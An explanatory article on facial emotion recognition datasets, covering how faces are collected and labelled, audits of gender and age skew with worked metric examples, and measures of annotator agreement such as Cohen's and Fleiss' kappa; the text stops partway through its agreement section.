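# Gender and Age Skew and Annotator Disagreement in Facial Emotion Datasets

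## What facial emotion datasets record and who labels them

Facial expression recognition (FER) automatically assigns an emotion category, such as happiness or anger, to an image or video of a face. It is part of a wider field, affect prediction, which estimates a person's emotional state from signals such as the face, voice, heart rate or skin conductance. Proposed uses include health care, assistive robots, online tutoring and driver monitoring.

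Most current FER systems are neural networks trained on faces that people have labelled with emotions, so their predictions depend heavily on whose faces are in the dataset and how people labelled them. The common datasets contain few children and old people, and they associate some expressions with one gender. Annotators also disagree more about the emotion on a face than about a visible activity, especially when the expression is weak.

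Psychologists of emotion were already working with photographs of faces and a short list of emotion words before machine learning was applied to facial emotion. A classifier needs similar material, an image and a label. *Labels and Emotions*, an article on how the two fields became connected, argues that this shared format made them highly compatible.

### One face from collection to prediction

In-the-wild datasets contain images that researchers gather from the internet or from films. A photograph of a woman smiling at a party might enter one through an image search, in which the collectors type in emotion words, often hundreds of them, and download the results. A search for "joyful" favours pictures that somebody chose to post and describe that way, so the selection starts before any annotator is involved.

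In a laboratory, the researcher picks the emotion first, then asks a volunteer to show it and photographs her under fixed lighting. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023) distinguish acted, induced and natural expressions in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*. A laboratory smile could be acted (the volunteer follows an instruction) or induced (she watches something funny).

Software then finds the face, crops it and usually discards the rest of the picture. Losing the surroundings can change which emotion the face seems to show. *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset* (Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) shows a child who seems surprised when the surroundings are hidden. In the full picture, he is blowing out birthday candles and looks engaged, happy and excited.

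Suppose ten annotators see the cropped smile, and seven choose happiness, two neutral and one contempt. A majority vote records "happiness" and drops the other three answers. A soft label keeps the whole distribution, as proportions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

The choice matters in training. For each image the network produces a probability *p* for every category *k*, and training usually adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss

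L = −Σ *q*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

where *q* is the label. Under the majority vote, *q* is 1 for happiness and 0 for everything else, so the loss keeps falling as the network's probability for happiness approaches 1. Under the soft label, the loss is lowest when the network gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first rule pushes the network towards certainty about a face on which three people in ten dissented.

The trained network returns a score for each category, and an application typically shows the highest one. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that in 2005 emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. These scores are best read as the software's relative confidence in each label, not as amounts of feeling.

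Some commercial tools measure facial movements before assigning an emotion label. *The influence of conscientiousness and context on the emotional response during understanding* used one such tool, the AFFDEX module, on learners. AFFDEX tracks changes in landmarks such as the eyebrows, lips and eyes, and combines them into seven labels: anger, sadness, disgust, contempt, fear, joy and confusion.

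### Three kinds of label

Emotion categories are the most common kind of label. Most public datasets use the six that the psychologist Paul Ekman proposed (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise), often with "neutral" added. A faint, polite smile gets the same "happiness" label as a broad grin, because the category doesn't record intensity.

Valence is a continuous scale from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal is a continuous scale from calm to activated. Schneider, Pavlitska and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference*, reviewed 25 datasets with such labels and found that the most common range was −1 to 1. On that scale, an annotator might give the smile a valence of 0.7 and an arousal of 0.3 (invented numbers, but typical of the format). If the woman burst out laughing, the arousal score would rise but the category would stay the same.

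Action units (AUs) describe facial movements without naming an emotion. They come from the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed. *Facial expression recognition for emotion perception* calls FACS the gold standard for the field. AU12 pulls the lip corners and AU6 raises the cheeks. A FACS coder would record the party smile as AU6 + AU12 and might record the polite smile as AU12 alone. The coder would also grade the strength of each AU from A (a trace) to E (the maximum).

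Systems often detect facial action units first and add an emotion word afterwards. *The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026), which accompanies an art installation about emotion recognition, describes a model that recognises action units, then outputs an emotion label with a confidence score. It calls that step "a physical measurement, renamed as an emotion". This is a critic's wording, but it identifies where description becomes interpretation. In datasets labelled with emotion categories or with valence and arousal, the annotator has already made that interpretation.

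### Felt, displayed and perceived emotion

Felt emotion is what a person feels, displayed expression is the movement of their face, and perceived emotion is the impression a stranger forms from a photograph. The three can differ. For example, a woman photographed at a party may be bored, smile out of politeness and look delighted to the stranger.

An outside annotator can label the perceived emotion and, with FACS training, can also code the facial movements. Only the person shown can report the feeling, and even they may exaggerate or misremember it. Of the 25 datasets in the survey by Schneider and colleagues, 13 rely on outside observers alone and six combine observers with self-assessment. The survey describes outside labels as more objective and consistent, but warns that observers have limited insight into what people feel. "Consistent" seems safer than "objective", because observers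 can share a mistake. Self-reports are generally unavailable for images from the web, because nobody can ask the person in the picture.

All of this matters more because faces do not reliably show what people feel. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) is the main review of the evidence. According to a press account reproduced in the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, the association chose five scientists from different theoretical camps, who spent two years reviewing more than 1,000 studies and, somewhat to their own surprise, agreed. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but facial movements vary a great deal across cultures, situations and individuals, and the same movement can accompany different emotions. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist who led the review, has said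 that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. She told The Verge that companies can detect a scowl, but that this is "not the same thing as detecting anger".

The second problem, scowls without anger, can cause many false reports of anger. Suppose people are angry in 5% of moments, scowl in 30% of those, and also scowl in 5% of all other moments because they are concentrating or squinting. Angry scowls then make up 1.5% of moments and other scowls 4.75%. A detector that identified scowls perfectly and reported each one as "anger" would be right about 24% of the time. Only the 30% relates to the evidence; the other inputs are made up, and changing them would change the result a lot.

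In 2021, Barrett and her colleagues found similar evidence when they analysed photographs of professional actors portraying detailed scenarios. *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*, from Northeastern Global News, reports that an actor portraying anger might scowl, frown or even laugh, and that a scowl sometimes expressed concentration. The photographs show how actors portray emotion, which is only indirect evidence of how people express emotions they feel.

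Facial movement is still informative. In *Spatiotemporal dynamics and substates underlie emotional signalling in facial movements*, 45 observers watched animations that reduced a face to moving points of light and judged whether it was angry, happy or sad. Their accuracy stayed above 60%, compared with about 33% for guessing. But the people filmed had produced those expressions for the study, so the result measures how well viewers recognise a display of emotion. Some displays are also easier to recognise than others. *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor* cites earlier work in which software could recognise happiness and surprise but had more trouble with anger, disgust, fear and sadness.

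The forum post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* argues that the strongest anti-Ekman position is false if the correlation between situations and expressions is above zero, and the strongest anti-Barrett position is false if it is below one. The actual correlation lies between the two, and how far it falls below one matters for FER.

On November 30, 2026, Northeastern Global News reported that scientists had hoped AI would settle how emotions divide into categories and whether each has its own facial expression, but that machine learning has not done so. One of the article's examples is a set of office doors in Beijing that a Canon subsidiary set up in 2020 to open when an employee smiles. The doors work well as smile detectors but don't measure whether the employee is amused.

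### The datasets

Eight datasets appear often in research on gender, age and annotator disagreement. Six consist largely of images from the web. The other two, the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces (KDEF) and the Chicago Face Database, come from laboratories.

| Dataset | Source of the faces | Size | Who labels each image | How answers become a label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FER2013 | Google image search | 35,887 small grey crops | The search word suggests the category; people reject errors | No vote |
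| FERPlus | The FER2013 images | Nearly the same set | 10 crowd workers | Vote counts released; users choose a majority or a soft label |
| AffectNet | Three search engines, six languages | Over 1 million images, about 440,000 labelled by hand | 1 annotator for most images | Nothing to merge |
| RAF-DB | Flickr | 29,672 images | About 40 annotators | Votes weighted by each annotator's estimated reliability |
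| ExpW | Google image search | 91,793 faces | Human annotators | One category per face, no votes released |
| EMOTIC | Google search and two public image collections | 23,571 images, 34,320 people | 1 crowd worker for training images, 5 for validation, 3 for testing | Nothing to merge in the training set |
| KDEF | Laboratory | 4,900 photographs of 70 people | The photographer's instruction is the label | No vote |
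| Chicago Face Database | Laboratory | 597 people in the main set | The instruction is the label; separate raters score each face | Ratings averaged for each face |

FER2013 was created for a machine learning contest. Its makers searched for images by combining 184 emotion words, such as "enraged", with words for gender, age and ethnicity. A person then checked that each resulting label was not plainly wrong, which is a much weaker test than asking someone what the face shows without suggesting an answer. A Microsoft team thought the original labels were too noisy, so it created FERPlus by having ten people relabel every image, with contempt as an extra category.

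AffectNet's makers prioritized scale. A dozen annotators labelled 440,000 images by hand, with only one annotator for most images, so each annotator's habits directly affected the labels. Published sizes for the dataset differ. Schneider and colleagues list only 287,651 training images and 3,999 test images, because annotators marked many of the 440,000 as "uncertain", "none" or "not a face".

By contrast, the Real-world Affective Faces Database (RAF-DB) has far fewer images, but around 40 annotators labeled each one. Their labels distinguish faces that most annotators matched to one emotion from faces whose labels cluster on two, such as happiness and surprise. A single annotator per image could not reveal this difference. RAF-DB puts the faces with two common labels in a separate "compound" set.

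EMOTIC instead shows annotators the whole scene, with a box around one person. They tick every category that applies, out of 26, and score valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the person seems) from 1 to 10. Kosti and colleagues screened their crowd workers with an emotional-intelligence questionnaire and sample images, then hid two control images in every batch of 20 and discarded the work of anyone who got those wrong. Screening like this catches careless workers, but it may also remove a few who read faces honestly and unusually. More than a quarter of the people in EMOTIC have a partly hidden or very blurred face, so it is only partly a facial dataset.

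Averaging also has a drawback, because an averaged label may describe no individual annotator's view. *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a study that had scanned five people's brains while they watched more than 2,000 video clips. The original team had interpreted the scans using emotion ratings from 9 to 17 other viewers per clip, after reducing each rating to yes or no and averaging across viewers. The reanalysis grouped each person's brain responses without assuming that everyone shared one structure. It found between 11 and 14 groups depending on the person, little overlap between people, and almost no relation to the averaged ratings. The result comes from brain scans of five people, and Barrett, a co-author, has a known position, so it doesn't transfer directly to photographs of faces. The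 concern about averaging still applies to them.

KDEF and the Chicago Face Database set the emotion label in advance instead of having people vote on it. KDEF volunteers rehearsed seven expressions, and the photographer took each one from five angles in two sessions. The Chicago database has a neutral portrait of every person and happy, angry and fearful portraits of some. In both datasets, the label records the expression the person was trying to show, rather than what they felt or how a viewer interpreted it.

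Posed faces are also easy for software. *Spiking neurons-based facial emotion recognition* cites a model that reached 96.51% accuracy on KDEF and 99.52% on JAFFE, a small set of posed photographs of Japanese women, but criticises the model's approach for failing to adapt to natural images. Most expressions people see, even early in life, are not strong, frontal and evenly lit. KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* reports on a study of this mismatch.

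### Where gender and age labels come from

Checking a dataset for gender or age skew requires knowing the gender and age of the people in it. That information can come from the people themselves, from someone judging their images, or from a classifier.

Laboratory researchers routinely ask volunteers for demographic details. The Chicago database records the gender its volunteers reported and strangers' estimates of their age, so a user can see both how volunteers identify and how old they look to others. Researchers who collect images from the web usually can't ask the people pictured. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues note that a person's demographics are rarely known in FER, although they affect the appearance that the network learns from. AFEW, a collection of film and television clips, is a partial exception because it lists the actor's name and age, and separately the character's age.

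For most in-the-wild datasets, only apparent gender and apparent age are available, meaning the labels an observer or a classifier assigns to the face. In EMOTIC, the crowd workers who scored valence, arousal and dominance also marked the person's gender and age range on the same screen. This is cheap, but one glance by one worker can shape both the emotion scores and the demographic labels, and any stereotype the worker holds can bias both.

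A classifier can process a million faces overnight, so it is the practical choice for comparing many datasets. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used FairFace, a public model that outputs an apparent gender and an age group, to profile twenty datasets. But FairFace has only two gender categories and a handful of age bands, and it makes errors. If it was also trained on few children and old people, those errors will probably be worst for the groups whose absence the researcher is trying to measure.

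## Gender and age in the composition of the datasets

A facial emotion dataset can be unbalanced in two ways. Representational skew means unequal shares of demographic groups in the dataset as a whole, such as nine men for every woman. Stereotypical skew means a statistical association between a group and an expression label, such as too few women among the angry faces. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues based their audit of twenty datasets on this distinction.

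Either skew can occur without the other. Here are two invented datasets of 1,000 faces, each half happy and half angry:

| Dataset | Happy women | Angry women | Happy men | Angry men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 50 | 450 | 450 |
| B | 350 | 150 | 150 | 350 |

Only 10% of the faces in dataset A are women's, but women and men in it are equally likely to look angry. Dataset B has 500 women and 500 men, but men's faces make up 70% of the angry ones. Someone who only counted women and men would reject A and approve B, missing the link between gender and anger in B.

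KDEF's volunteers were all aged 20 to 30, but the same people appear under every label, so the mix of ages and genders does not vary by emotion. In FERPlus, the gender balance does vary. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022), in *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*, ran the FairFace classifier on the dataset and found 50.1% women overall, but 36.3% among the angry faces and 61.3% among the happy ones.

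### Measuring the two skews

The effective number of groups comes from ecology, where it describes the diversity of species in a habitat. If *p*ᵢ is the share of group *i*, then

N = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

N ranges from 1, when everyone belongs to one group, to the number of groups, when all groups are the same size. For gender in dataset A, the exponent is −(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9) = 0.325, so N = exp(0.325) = 1.38. Dataset A is about as diverse in gender as a dataset with 1.38 equal groups. For dataset B, N is 2.

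Evenness divides the logarithm of N by its maximum for the R groups that are present:

E = ln N / ln R.

Dataset A has an evenness of 0.325 / 0.693 = 0.47, and dataset B has 1. Evenness ignores missing groups because R doesn't count them. A dataset with half its people in their twenties and half in their thirties also has an evenness of 1, although it contains no children and no old people. The effective number shows this gap, since it would be only 2 out of FairFace's nine age bands. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend using both measures.

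Cramér's V measures stereotypical skew. It compares the count *n*ᵢⱼ for group *i* and label *j* with the count *e*ᵢⱼ that independence predicts, which is the group's total times the label's total, divided by all *n* faces:

χ² = Σ (*n*ᵢⱼ − *e*ᵢⱼ)² / *e*ᵢⱼ

V = √[(χ²/*n*) / min(groups − 1, labels − 1)]

If the two variables were independent, each cell in dataset B would contain 250 faces, but every cell differs from that by 100. So χ² = 4 × 100² / 250 = 160, and V = √(160/1,000) = 0.4. In dataset A, every cell matches its expected count, so V is 0.

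For two genders, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues call V weak below 0.1, medium from 0.1 to 0.3 and strong from 0.3 to 0.5. Statistics textbooks often start small associations at 0.1 and medium ones at 0.3, so a V of 0.2 can be called either medium or small, and it is safer to report the number.

### Few children and few old people

*Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases* (Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla, 2021) reviews 130 emotion datasets from 1996 to 2020, found by searching two publication databases. Of these, 55 contain only audio, so the review's figures don't describe facial datasets alone. Only 49 of the 130 datasets had a reported age range for their participants. On average the range ran from about 20 to about 45, and its width showed no clear change over the years.

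Adults aged 20 to 40 appeared in more of these datasets than any other age group, while children and people over 65 appeared in far fewer. The counts probably understate the shortage of both groups, because a dataset counted as covering an age group if its reported age range reached that group. A dataset with a range of 19 to 66, for example, counted as covering people over 65 even if it had only one 66-year-old.

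Audits of individual images usually need software to estimate age. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues started with 55 candidate datasets and kept the 20 they could obtain that had real images with the six Ekman categories. Using FairFace to estimate age, they found the narrowest age profiles in laboratory datasets. Three internet collections (RAF-DB, ExpW and MMAFEDB) had the broadest, each with an effective number of age bands of at least 5.7 out of nine.

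*Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee et al., 2025) covers 24 datasets, including several made specifically for children or the elderly. It is mainly a benchmark, with new similarity metrics for how well a model trained on one dataset works on another, but it also profiles the people in the images. Ages came from existing labels where possible and from the MiVOLO classifier otherwise. People aged 20 to 40 made up 55% of the images and those aged 40 to 60 made up 21%. Under-18s made up 17% and over-60s 7%, compared with roughly 30% and 14% of the world population.

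The most extreme figure comes from *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025), which merged AffectNet, ExpW, FER2013 and RAF-DB, about 430,000 images, and estimated ages with the open-source package DeepFace. By these estimates, 98.6% of the faces were between 16 and 53, 0.3% were 15 or younger, and 1.0% were over 54. The shares across the four age bands give an effective number of 2.1 and an evenness of 0.53.

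DeepFace's estimate that 98.6% of faces are aged 16 to 53 is probably too high. MiVOLO classed 17% of faces in the 2025 benchmark as under 18. Child-focused datasets can't account for that share, because the largest has only about 6,400 images and the pool also includes AffectNet and ExpW. MiVOLO must therefore have classed many faces in the big internet datasets as under 18 too. FairFace's results also conflict with DeepFace's. Only five of FairFace's nine age bands overlap with the range from 16 to 53, so a dataset limited to that range can't have an effective number of age bands above 5. RAF-DB and ExpW both scored at least 5.7. Most likely, DeepFace gives many young and old faces an age nearer the middle.

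So the shortage of children and old people appears in every audit, but its size depends heavily on the estimator.

The measured age skew also depends on the standard of comparison. The world has fewer people over 70 than people in their twenties, so even a random sample of humanity would not have equal shares in nine age bands. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *DSAP*, therefore also compared their twenty datasets with the world's age distribution in 2021. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was only 0.06 higher than with equal shares, so the world's age distribution explains little of the skew.

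### Gender totals

Gender looks balanced in the typical dataset, though individual datasets can be far from even. Of the 130 datasets that Saakyan and colleagues reviewed, 94 reported participants' gender, and the median share of men did not differ significantly from one half (p = 0.70).

The survey of valence and arousal datasets by Schneider and colleagues lists the number of women and men among the participants of 17 datasets, three of which record body signals without filming the face. The share of women ranges from 3 of 15 people in WESAD to 93 of 150 in SEMAINE, and is 13 of 60 in DEFE, a dataset of drivers. Eight of the datasets have more women, eight have more men and one is equal. Together, they have 759 women and 874 men, or 46% women. The survey says that unequal datasets usually have more women and counts nine of these, but one of the nine is VAD, where the numbers refer to annotators.

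Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022), in *Female, white, 27?*, had four human coders, rather than a classifier, estimate the gender and age of 526 people in nine action unit datasets. The coders agreed on gender for everyone except one child. Women appeared in 50.64% of the frames overall, but most people under 22 were women and most people over 34 were men. A model trained on these frames would therefore have few examples of older women.

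| Source of the gender and age labels | Datasets | Gender | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports by the makers | 130 (94 gave gender, 49 age) | Median close to half | Average range about 20 to 45 |
| Four human coders | 9 | 50.6% of frames show women | 71% of frames show people aged 20 to 30 |
| FairFace | 20 | Close to half in most | People in their twenties dominate most |
| MiVOLO and existing labels | 24 | Gap under 20 points in most | 55% aged 20 to 40 |
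| DeepFace | 4 | 37.8% women | 98.6% aged 16 to 53 |

Only DeepFace shows a clear gender imbalance in the totals, at about 62% men, and this figure may not be reliable.

### Too few angry women, too many happy ones

Hosseini and colleagues published a joint table of expression, age and gender for the merged datasets. Women are 37.8% of the faces, and anger is 8.1% of the labels. If gender and expression were independent, women labeled angry would make up 0.378 × 8.1% = 3.1% of all faces. In the table they make up 1.4%, less than half that. Women labeled happy would make up 0.378 × 41.8% = 15.8% under the same assumption, but they make up 20.0%.

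| Expression | All faces (%) | Women expected (%) | Women found (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happiness | 41.8 | 15.8 | 20.0 |
| Neutral | 27.7 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Sadness | 10.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Anger | 8.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Surprise | 6.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Fear | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Disgust | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Women are 38% of all faces in the collection, 48% of the happy faces and 17% of the angry ones. Hosseini and colleagues write that happiness shows no significant gender disparity, because it has nearly as many women as men (20.0% against 21.8%). But this compares raw counts, and since 62% of all the faces are men, women are overrepresented among the happy ones.

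Cramér's V for gender and expression in this table is about 0.20. It summarises all seven expressions, so it doesn't show which ones account for the association. For a single combination, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend Ducher's Z, which divides the deviation from independence by the largest deviation possible in that direction. The share of angry women is 1.4%, compared with 3.1% expected under independence. The lowest possible share is zero, so Z = (1.4 − 3.1)/3.1, or about −0.54. The share of happy women is 20.0%, compared with 15.8% expected. It would be 37.8% if every woman were happy, so Z = (20.0 − 15.8)/(37.8 − 15.8) = 0.19. By this measure, the shortage of angry women is more severe than the excess of happy women.

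Age is also linked to anger. People aged 33 to 53 make up 38% of the merged collection but 47% of its angry faces, while their share of happy faces is close to their share of the whole collection. Children make up only 0.3% of the faces, and most of their cells round to zero, so the table is too coarse to show whether they have a similar skew. In ExpW, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that infants were underrepresented under the labels disgust and happiness, and people in their fifties under fear.

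The summary scores in *Faces of Fairness* are harder to use than its table. Hosseini and colleagues average seven metrics into one bias score per dataset, from 27.9% for FER2013 to 30.4% for AffectNet. One of the seven is a form of mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's gender helps predict the label. Their printed formula gives about 0.02 for the merged table, but they report 0.26 to 0.33 for the separate datasets. They say they customised all the metrics, which may explain the difference but leaves the scores without a clear meaning.

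Annotators may label the same facial movement differently on a man's face and a woman's. This annotation bias would produce the same table, so none of this proves that the women photographed were rarely angry.

### Are 62% of the faces men?

FairFace's results for the same datasets are inconsistent with a figure of 62% men. FERPlus uses the FER2013 images, and FairFace classified 50.1% of the people in them as women. The DSAP paper by Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also compares FairFace profiles across seven internet datasets, including all four that Hosseini merged. Every pair had a gender similarity above 0.94. With two groups, similarity is 1 minus the difference in the share of women, so the shares in any two datasets differ by less than six points. That puts women between 44% and 56% in each of the four datasets, so merging them can't produce a dataset with only 38% women.

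MiVOLO's results agree with FairFace's. Gaya-Morey and colleagues report that the gap between women and men is less than 20 points in most datasets, and they name the exceptions. None of the four datasets is among them, though a split of 62% to 38% would be a gap of 24 points.

RAF-DB's annotators also labelled gender, so FairFace's range can be checked against human labels. Its makers report 52% female, 43% male and 5% unsure, which fits that range. This doesn't establish the gender balance of the merged images, because RAF-DB supplies at most 7% of them. AffectNet supplies about two thirds and could in principle have a large male majority that RAF-DB lacks.

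FairFace's published gender accuracy is above 92% on its own test images and three other datasets, while DeepFace's developers report 97.44%, so DeepFace should be more accurate. Even if every FairFace error labelled a man as a woman and every DeepFace error labelled a woman as a man, their estimates would differ by at most 8 + 2.6 = 10.6 percentage points. The actual difference is about 12 points if FairFace's estimate of a nearly even gender split in the merged collection is correct. At least one classifier must then be less accurate on emotion datasets than on its own tests, which is unsurprising because the faces are often small, blurred or contorted.

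Oulu-CASIA, a laboratory dataset, is 73.8% men according to its creators. When Dominguez-Catena and colleagues grouped datasets by their FairFace gender profile, those in the male-dominated group ranged from 60% to 68% men, so FairFace must have underestimated the share of men in Oulu-CASIA by about six percentage points. The same error could explain some of the balance it finds in other datasets. Still, two classifiers and one set of human labels point to a roughly even split in AffectNet, and only DeepFace points to a large male majority. Two people labelling a random 1,000 AffectNet faces could estimate the share of women to within about three percentage points, which would largely settle the question.

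Hosseini and colleagues argue that because they used one estimator throughout, its inaccuracies "affect all groups equally" and leave relative differences between datasets intact. This argument, which the FairFace audits use in a weaker form, can be tested with simple arithmetic.

Suppose that half the people in a dataset are women, and that the classifier labels 25% of women as men but only 1% of men as women. The measured share of women would be 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 38%, almost exactly Hosseini's result. (The 25% is a hypothetical figure chosen to match that result.) Such errors would also shrink differences between datasets. A dataset with 70% women would appear to have 53%, and one with 30% would appear to have 23%, so a gap of 40 percentage points would shrink to 30. The ranking of datasets by share of women is certain to be correct only if the error rates are the same in all of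 them. That is unlikely, because FER2013 consists of grey images 48 pixels wide and AffectNet of larger colour photographs.

The defence works better for the link between gender and expression. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues built training subsets of AffectNet in which the rarer gender fixed the size of each class: 6,962 for anger and 54,241 for happiness. AffectNet's training set has 24,882 angry and 134,415 happy faces. Assuming that women are the rarer gender among the angry faces and men among the happy ones, FairFace's shares can be worked out and compared with the others:

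| Classifier and dataset | Women, all faces | Women, angry faces | Women, happy faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFace, four merged datasets | 38% | 17% | 48% |
| FairFace, AffectNet | About 50% | 28% | 60% |
| FairFace, FERPlus | 50% | 36% | 61% |

The classifiers give different figures in the first column, but in every row women are under-represented among angry faces and over-represented among happy ones. If DeepFace missed 25% of women regardless of expression, FairFace's AffectNet figures would become 22% for angry faces and 45% for happy ones. DeepFace's actual figures were 17% and 48%. This small difference could arise if DeepFace missed angry women more often than smiling ones, but the other three datasets in the merger could also explain it.

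The stereotypical skew is therefore much better established than the male majority.

### Where the skews come from

None of these audits tested causes, so explanations have to be inferred from how researchers collect images. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found more representational skew in laboratory datasets and more stereotypical skew in internet datasets, especially for gender.

A laboratory can ask every volunteer for every expression, which removes the association between person and label. The laboratory datasets GEMEP, iSAFE and CK+ include only some expressions for each person, and they show as much stereotypical skew in age as the internet datasets do.

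The faces under each label in an internet dataset depend on what photographers take and what search engines return. The searches for FER2013 specified gender, which may be why its gender totals are so even. But a search for "enraged woman" can still return fewer usable faces than a search for "enraged man". News and sports photographs probably add to the number of angry male faces, since politicians, coaches and athletes are often photographed shouting, and for a long time most of them were men. Family and stock pictures tend to show people smiling. These explanations are plausible but unmeasured.

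In datasets drawn from film, casting and scripts also affect who appears and which emotions they show. SFEW consists of film frames found by searching subtitles for particular expressions, so the scripts had already determined which characters showed which emotions. FairFace classifies most of the people in SFEW as being in their twenties and thirties, ages at which actors get plenty of work. But CAER-S, another dataset taken from the screen, shows less stereotypical skew for gender and age than SFEW, so the choice of material matters too.

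Consent rules limit the number of children in the datasets. Researchers who film a child generally need a parent's permission, which doesn't always cover sharing the images. ERIK, the only dataset of children that Pahl and colleagues used, has 13 children and remains unpublished. CAFE has photographs of 154 children aged 2 to 8, but Gaya-Morey and colleagues could not get access to it. EmoReact required no recruitment because its videos come from a YouTube channel that films children reacting to things.

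Convenience largely determines the ages of adults in these datasets. University laboratories can recruit students cheaply, and students are mostly in their late teens and twenties. KDEF and WSEFEP, a Polish set of posed photographs, both cover ages 20 to 30. Datasets with a reason to recruit elsewhere include older people. UNBC, which records patients with shoulder pain, consists mostly of people over 35. Lifespan and FACES, which were designed for studying ageing, include people aged 80 and over.

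### Two datasets that strain the metrics

JAFFE has 213 photographs of ten Japanese women, so its effective number of genders is 1. Its evenness for gender is undefined because the formula gives ln 1 / ln 1, which is zero divided by zero. Cramér's V for gender is also undefined because its denominator is zero.

The similarity measures in DSAP avoid this problem by comparing a dataset with an ideal version of itself. For JAFFE, which is all female, they return 1, the best possible score, for both evenness and stereotypical skew. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues defend these scores by arguing that a single group can't be uneven. This is mathematically sound, but a reader who saw only those two scores would think the dataset was perfectly balanced. JAFFE's representational score, which compares it with an even gender split, is 0.5.

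JAFFE's makers never intended it as general training data, and ten women are a reasonable sample for some psychological questions. But merging it with other datasets can create an association between gender and expression. Suppose one dataset has 210 women, with 30 faces for each of seven expressions, and another has 210 men, with 90 happy faces and 20 for each other expression. Neither can contain such an association alone, because each has only one gender. In the merged dataset, women are half of all faces but a quarter of the happy ones, an imbalance that auditing each source separately would miss.

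LIRIS-CSE has 208 video clips of 12 children with an average age of about seven. FairFace assigns 94% of the dataset to one age band and 6% to another, which gives an evenness of 0.343 and an effective number of 1.27. On these scores it's one of the most skewed datasets available. But it's the only one of the twenty made up of children, so adding it to a training collection would reduce the overall age skew. A low diversity score is therefore weak evidence of whether a dataset is useful alongside others.

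Its stereotypical skew is also difficult to interpret because the dataset has only 12 children, and not all of them show every expression. One older child who happened to look surprised a lot could create an association between age and surprise. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues deliberately did not correct for sample size, because a model learns from whatever is in the dataset, accidental or not. This is sensible for predicting what a model will learn, but the result can't support conclusions about children in general.

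Counting images makes LIRIS-CSE look bigger than it is, because its roughly 26,000 frames show the same 12 faces. Pahl and colleagues found a similar problem in their action unit data, where a peak at age 19 came mostly from one long video of one woman. Reporting the number of people alongside the number of images in an audit would reveal both problems.

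## Why annotators agree less on emotions than on activities

Every count of angry women or happy men depends on annotators' judgments of which faces look angry or happy, and two annotators often judge the same face differently. They seem to disagree less about whether someone is walking, drinking or holding a phone, and most of the available figures support this. But few studies directly compare emotion and activity labels on the same material, and activity labels are less consistent than one might expect.

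### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It includes matches that happen by chance, which are more common when both annotators use the same label most of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if annotators assigned labels to faces at random, each using every label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

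The correction can be large. Suppose two annotators sort 100 faces into "happy" and "not happy" and match on 90 of them:

| | Both "happy" | Both "not happy" | One of each | Agreement | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels equally common | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| "Happy" covers 90% of faces | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 |

When the two labels are equally common, *p*ₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so κ = 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. When each annotator labels 90% of the faces "happy", *p*ₑ rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so κ = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. The lower value reflects a real problem, because at least one annotator chose "not happy" for 15 faces, but both chose it for only five of those.

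In emotion datasets, happiness and neutral faces are common, and fear and disgust are rare. Percent agreement can therefore make the labels look more reliable than they are, and a low kappa for a rare emotion may partly reflect its rarity.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. For each item, it uses the share of annotator pairs that match. If *n* people label a face and *n*ⱼ of them choose category *j*, that share is

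P = Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

For the party smile with seven votes for happiness, two for neutral and one for contempt, P = (42 + 2 + 0)/90 = 0.49. Fewer than half of the pairs of annotators agree, although 70% of the annotators chose happiness. Fleiss' kappa averages P over all items, then corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

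α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha allows for missing answers and can count a near miss as less serious than a large one. On a scale from 0 to 3, for example, it can use squared differences, so scores of 2 and 3 add 1 to the disagreement while scores of 0 and 3 add 9.

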